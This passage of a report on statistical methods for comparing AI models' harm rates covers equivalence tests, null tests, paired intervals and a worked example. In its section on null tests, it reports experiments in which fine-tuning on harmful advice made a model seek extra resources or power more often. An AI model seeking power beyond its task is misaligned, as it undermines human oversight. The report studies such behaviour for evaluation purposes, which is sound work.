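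The evaluator should decide in advance which judge to use, which responses to exclude and which statistical test to run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, calls this preregistration. Under it, evaluators document and approve the experiments, and even draft the report, before they start working with the model.

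Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings until a model performs well, which can fit the set-up to the particular items used. The International Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for this tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score, though it says the absolute numbers matter more than the percentages. On a 500-item test, scoring only a quarter of the items doubles the standard error. An evaluator who needs little tuning can keep most of the items for the final score.

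The split should be random, so that both parts sample the same population. Variants of one item should stay in the same part, because tuning on one variant would also tune the set-up to the others. A neutral organisation can hold the hidden part. NIST (2026) has started a testing service that runs volunteers' models on data that the developers cannot see.

### Showing that two models are equally safe

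A test may find no significant difference only because it is too small, as with the 400 prompts in "Comparing rates of harmful behaviour that is rare". Even if both models had failed on 8 prompts each, with none in common, the 90% interval for the gap between their harm rates would extend 1.6 percentage points either side of zero, which is almost as large as the 2% harm rate.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator sets a margin $m$ in advance and assumes that the models differ by at least that much until the data show otherwise. This takes two one-sided tests, one to rule out that K's harm rate is at least $m$ higher than J's and one to rule out that it is at least $m$ lower. If each test uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the gap lies inside the margin:

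$$-m < \hat{d} - 1.645\,SE \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{d} + 1.645\,SE < m$$

Here $\hat{d}$ is the measured gap and $SE$ is its standard error. If the true gap is $m$ or more, evaluators who use this procedure will wrongly conclude equivalence at most 5% of the time.

For an 80% chance of showing equivalence between two models that really are equal, the number of items is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

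where $\sigma^2$ is the paired variance for one item. This is about 9% more than the number needed to detect a gap of size $m$. An evaluator who only wants to show that K is not worse than J needs just one of the two tests, and about 28% fewer items than for full equivalence.

Evaluators should base the margin on how much additional harm people would accept. A margin of one percentage point may be reasonable at a harm rate of 5%, but at 0.1% it would allow harmful responses to become almost eleven times as common. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 points at that lower rate would take about 17,000 prompts if the models never fail on the same prompt.

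The evaluator must also choose the margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin would make any two models count as equivalent. In experiments on changes in model behaviour (see "How much a comparison moves when the answers are redrawn"), Kaplan reports the smallest margin that each result would satisfy and lets readers judge whether it is small enough. Kaplan uses 5 points as a reference but acknowledges that he did not fix it before measuring.

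Claims that two models match on several kinds of harm need extra care. To show that K matches J in each of 12 hazard categories, an evaluator doesn't have to correct for multiple tests, because the claim already requires passing every test. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, two identical models would pass all 12 only about 7% of the time.

### During the run

Every model should answer the same items under the same conditions, even if that means rerunning an older model with a published score. Small differences in set-up can change results a great deal. Beyer and colleagues ran one standard attack on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat format, token filter and numerical precision, and the attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

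Some differences between models' set-ups are legitimate. The International Network says grading should always be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. An evaluator who tailors the prompts should spend similar effort on each model, or the comparison will partly measure differences in effort.

Miller recommends repeating answers until the answer noise left in each item's average is much smaller than the item noise. The first few repeats usually bring most of the benefit, as in the calculation in "How much a comparison moves when the answers are redrawn".

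Scoring the responses with a second judge shows whether the result depends on how the first one classifies harm. The International Network recommends checking judges against human labels on a representative sample, and mentions a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, this method adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the sample (human minus judge) to the judge's average over all the responses. The correction removes the judge's bias but adds noise. If people label 500 responses from each of two models and disagree with the judge on 4% of them, the correction to the gap between the models has a standard error of about 1.3 points. That would be acceptable for a ten-point gap but too large to detect a one-point gap reliably.

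### A model compared with itself

A null test compares two independent sets of answers from the same model to the same items. The true gap is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. If many more do, the intervals are too narrow or the setup changed between runs.

Kaplan used this test in a study of fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Forty configurations of two open models answered every question twice. On questions about whether a model would seek more resources or power than its task needs, 2 of the 40 intervals excluded zero. On questions about accepting human oversight, 1 did, and on harmful requests, none did. The intervals therefore passed the test. Two runs of the same configuration still typically differed by about 3 points on the questions about resources and power, so anyone who compared single runs without intervals could easily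 have reported a 3-point change in behaviour where none had occurred.

A null test checks answer noise, the judge's consistency and the software. It does not check item noise, which cancels when the same model answers the same items twice. For the same reason, it can't show that an analyst has wrongly treated related items as independent. Kaplan's 180 resource questions consisted of six paraphrases of each of 30 originals, and the intervals were computed by resampling the originals, which is the right method when paraphrases are related.

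The two runs in a null test should also differ in whatever ways the runs in the real comparison do. Kaplan found that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, and a null test on one server would miss that variation.

A test also has to detect real differences. Kaplan fine-tuned a model on subtly harmful medical advice and confirmed that it declined extra resources or power 12 points less often than a version trained on correct advice. The battery of 35 harmful requests was much less sensitive. It could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points, so finding no change there is weak evidence that the model's behavior stayed the same.

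The same experiments show that an equivalence result may hold only in the setting tested. When three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, the model scored within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points lower. A developer who tested only with reasoning on could have declared the two versions equivalent and then deployed the model with reasoning off to save money.

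### After the run

The main result should be the gap between the models and its interval, because readers cannot work out a paired gap from two separate scores. Miller suggests a table that gives the gap, its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation $r$ between the models' item scores. The correlation lets readers check the paired standard error from those of the two scores:

$$SE_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

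If the items come in groups, the table should also give the number of groups and use clustered standard errors. If there are more than two models, the evaluator should apply Holm's procedure, described in "From scores to ranks on leaderboards", to every comparison made, including any that the report leaves out.

A reanalysis by Chandrahas shows why item-level results matter. It compared the MMLU scores of nine models from the Llama 3 report. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. The item-level results were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing the results by question would shrink the standard errors by about 30%, and all three gaps would then be significant.

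Developers have good reasons to keep some test items secret, especially dangerous ones. They can still make paired and clustered analyses possible by publishing each model's result on every item, with each item identified only by an anonymous number and a group label.

### One comparison from start to finish

A developer wants to replace model J with a cheaper model, K. J responds harmfully to about 2% of direct requests for dangerous help, and the developer will accept a difference of less than one percentage point.

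In a pilot on other prompts, the two models differed on about 3% of prompts, with one responding harmfully and the other not. With that variance and a one-point margin, the equivalence formula requires about 2,570 independent prompts. The developer's prompts come in groups of four wordings of the same request. If results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the number required rises by 30%, to about 3,340. The developer has 1,700 requests, picks half of them at random, and keeps all four wordings of each, 3,400 prompts in total, hidden until the final run.

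Before that run, the developer writes down how to reach a verdict:

1. If the 90% interval for the gap lies within one point of zero on both sides, the models are equivalent.
2. If it does not, and the 95% interval excludes zero, the model with the lower harm rate is better.
3. In any other case, the comparison is unresolved.

Both models then answer every prompt, and J answers them all again for the null test. J gives 72 harmful responses the first time and 69 the second, a gap of 0.09 points with a standard error of 0.21, so the null test shows no problem. The comparison between J's first run and K looks like this:

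| | K harmful | K safe |
|---|---|---|
| J harmful | 28 | 44 |
| J safe | 54 | 3,274 |

K's harm rate is 2.41% and J's is 2.12%, a gap of 0.29 points. The ordinary paired standard error is also 0.29 points, and accounting for the groups raises it to 0.33. The 90% interval runs from −0.25 to 0.84, so the verdict is that the models are equivalent.

A stricter second judge grades the same 6,800 responses and finds 90 harmful ones from J and 101 from K. The interval becomes −0.25 to 0.89, and the verdict does not change. If it had changed, the choice would have depended on which judge's definition of harm to accept, and the developer should have reported the comparison as unresolved.

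The null test also shows how much repeating each prompt would have helped. J's two runs disagreed on 51 prompts, while J and K disagreed on 98. If K's answers vary as much as J's, about half the variance in the comparison comes from answer noise, so even unlimited repeats would cut the standard error by only about 30%.

Other results on the same prompts would have led to different verdicts:

| Only J harmful | Only K harmful | Gap in points | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
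|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 54 | 0.29 | −0.25 to 0.84 | −0.36 to 0.94 | Equivalent |
| 14 | 30 | 0.47 | 0.10 to 0.84 | 0.03 to 0.91 | Equivalent |
| 42 | 62 | 0.59 | 0.03 to 1.15 | −0.08 to 1.26 | Unresolved |
| 30 | 85 | 1.62 | 1.03 to 2.21 | 0.92 to 2.32 | J is better |

In the second row, K is significantly more harmful than J, but the verdict is still "equivalent" because the developer decided that gaps below one point do not matter. Such gaps can add up. If each of five successive replacements is half a point worse than the model it replaces, all five could pass the test while the harm rate rises from 2% to 4.5%. The developer should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed reference model.

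The full test takes 10,200 responses and 17,000 gradings. The null test and the second judge account for a third of the responses and 60% of the gradings. A developer whose budget doesn't cover the full test should drop these two parts before cutting the number of prompts, and say so in the report.

### Points of disagreement

Many charts show error bars of one standard error on either side of the score. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo argues that these bars mislead readers, who tend to assume that the bars almost certainly contain the true value when they contain it only about 68% of the time. Arawjo recommends clearly labelled 95% intervals, preferably drawn as bars that fade towards the ends so that readers do not treat the edge as a sharp boundary.

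Standard-error bars have an accidental advantage for comparing models on the same items. If the models' item scores have a correlation of 0.5, the bars just touch when the gap is two paired standard errors, which is almost exactly the threshold for significance at the 5% level. Bars showing 95% intervals would still overlap substantially at that gap. But at other correlations, touching standard-error bars don't mark the threshold, and the chart doesn't show the correlation. Plotting the gap itself with a 95% interval avoids this problem. Standard errors are still useful in tables, where readers may want to combine them.

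A second disagreement is about hierarchical models, which estimate the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each item together. A simple version uses the item response formula from "Comparing rates of harmful behaviour that is rare", with the same discrimination for every item and difficulties that follow a normal distribution. NIST used models of this family, called generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. When the mixed models' assumptions held, they gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals.

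Evaluators can also check whether more of the noise comes from the choice of questions or from variation between answers to the same question. In NIST's data, the language models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies. Their results varied more from question to question on the tables, and more between repeated answers to the same question on the fallacies. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore add more table questions, but collect more answers to each fallacy question.

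These statistical models require extra assumptions. The simple version above assumes that a hard item is equally hard for every AI model. If the AI models have different strengths, the interval for a gap between them can be too narrow unless the analyst adds a term for those differences. NIST notes that the statistical models come with some ways to check their assumptions.

Analysts can fit hierarchical models with either frequentist or Bayesian methods, and the two usually agree on large tests. A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, a starting assumption about which values are likely, and the choice of prior matters when failures are rare. If a model gives no harmful responses to 100 prompts, a prior that treats all harm rates as equally likely gives a 95% upper bound of 2.9%. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight on extreme rates, gives 1.9%. For a large test with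 independent items, the plain paired interval is easier to check. For small or grouped tests, the Bayesian methods that Bowyer and colleagues tested are better, as long as the evaluator states the prior and tries another.

Evaluators also disagree about whether a fixed set of important tasks has item noise. It has none if the claim is only about accuracy on those tasks, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. Suppose a model passes half of 50 tasks, and item noise and answer noise are equal. With one answer per task, the standard error is 7.1 points if the tasks represent a larger population and 5.0 if they don't. With ten answers per task, the standard errors are 5.2 and 1.6 points.

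Evaluators can decide whether to account for item noise by asking whether they would accept a different 50 tasks of the same kind as an equally good test. A laboratory that wants to know whether a model can carry out 50 specific procedures can ignore item noise, because it would not accept other procedures as a substitute. A developer who uses 50 jailbreak prompts to judge how a model will respond to attackers has to account for it, because attackers will write new prompts.

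### Current practice

Few benchmark papers follow even the basic steps. Arawjo cites a review of 445 benchmark papers by Bean and colleagues (2025), which found that only 16% used any statistical test. Arawjo sees more error bars in developers' recent charts, but most show standard errors and many have no clear label. Anthropic labels one set of bars only as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems". If that means resampling the answers to each problem, the bars leave out item noise. Arawjo found only one report that used 95% intervals as error bars, and it came from METR, an independent evaluator.

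Official guidance now covers much of the procedure, though mainly for tests of capability. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), NIST sought comments on a draft set of voluntary practices, which includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026), it sought comments on a draft about uplift, which is how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task.

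The International Network asks for repeated answers and uncertainty estimates, and for a power calculation where possible. But it doesn't cover tests of how a model tends to behave, tests of safeguards, or the interpretation of results, so most comparisons of harm rates are outside its scope.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network, Appendix 3 of the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may help with all three. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* exempts the lighter evaluations, such as automated ones, that developers run throughout a model's life from these requirements.

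According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid external evaluation under the code by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly through comparable benchmark results. An equivalence test with a margin fixed in advance would support that claim well, but the absence of a significant difference would not.

Free software handles most of the calculations. Chandrahas's evalci reads item-level results from two common evaluation programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, and computes paired tests, Holm corrections and clustered intervals. For an equivalence test, an analyst can give it the item-by-item differences and ask for a 90% interval. Its standard power formula assumes unpaired models, so paired comparisons need the simulation option. Arawjo's evalstats selects interval methods that performed well in simulations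 of small tests. Inspect, an evaluation framework that the International Network recommends, reports standard errors for single scores, but Miller's clustered and paired formulas need item-level results and a record of which items belong together.
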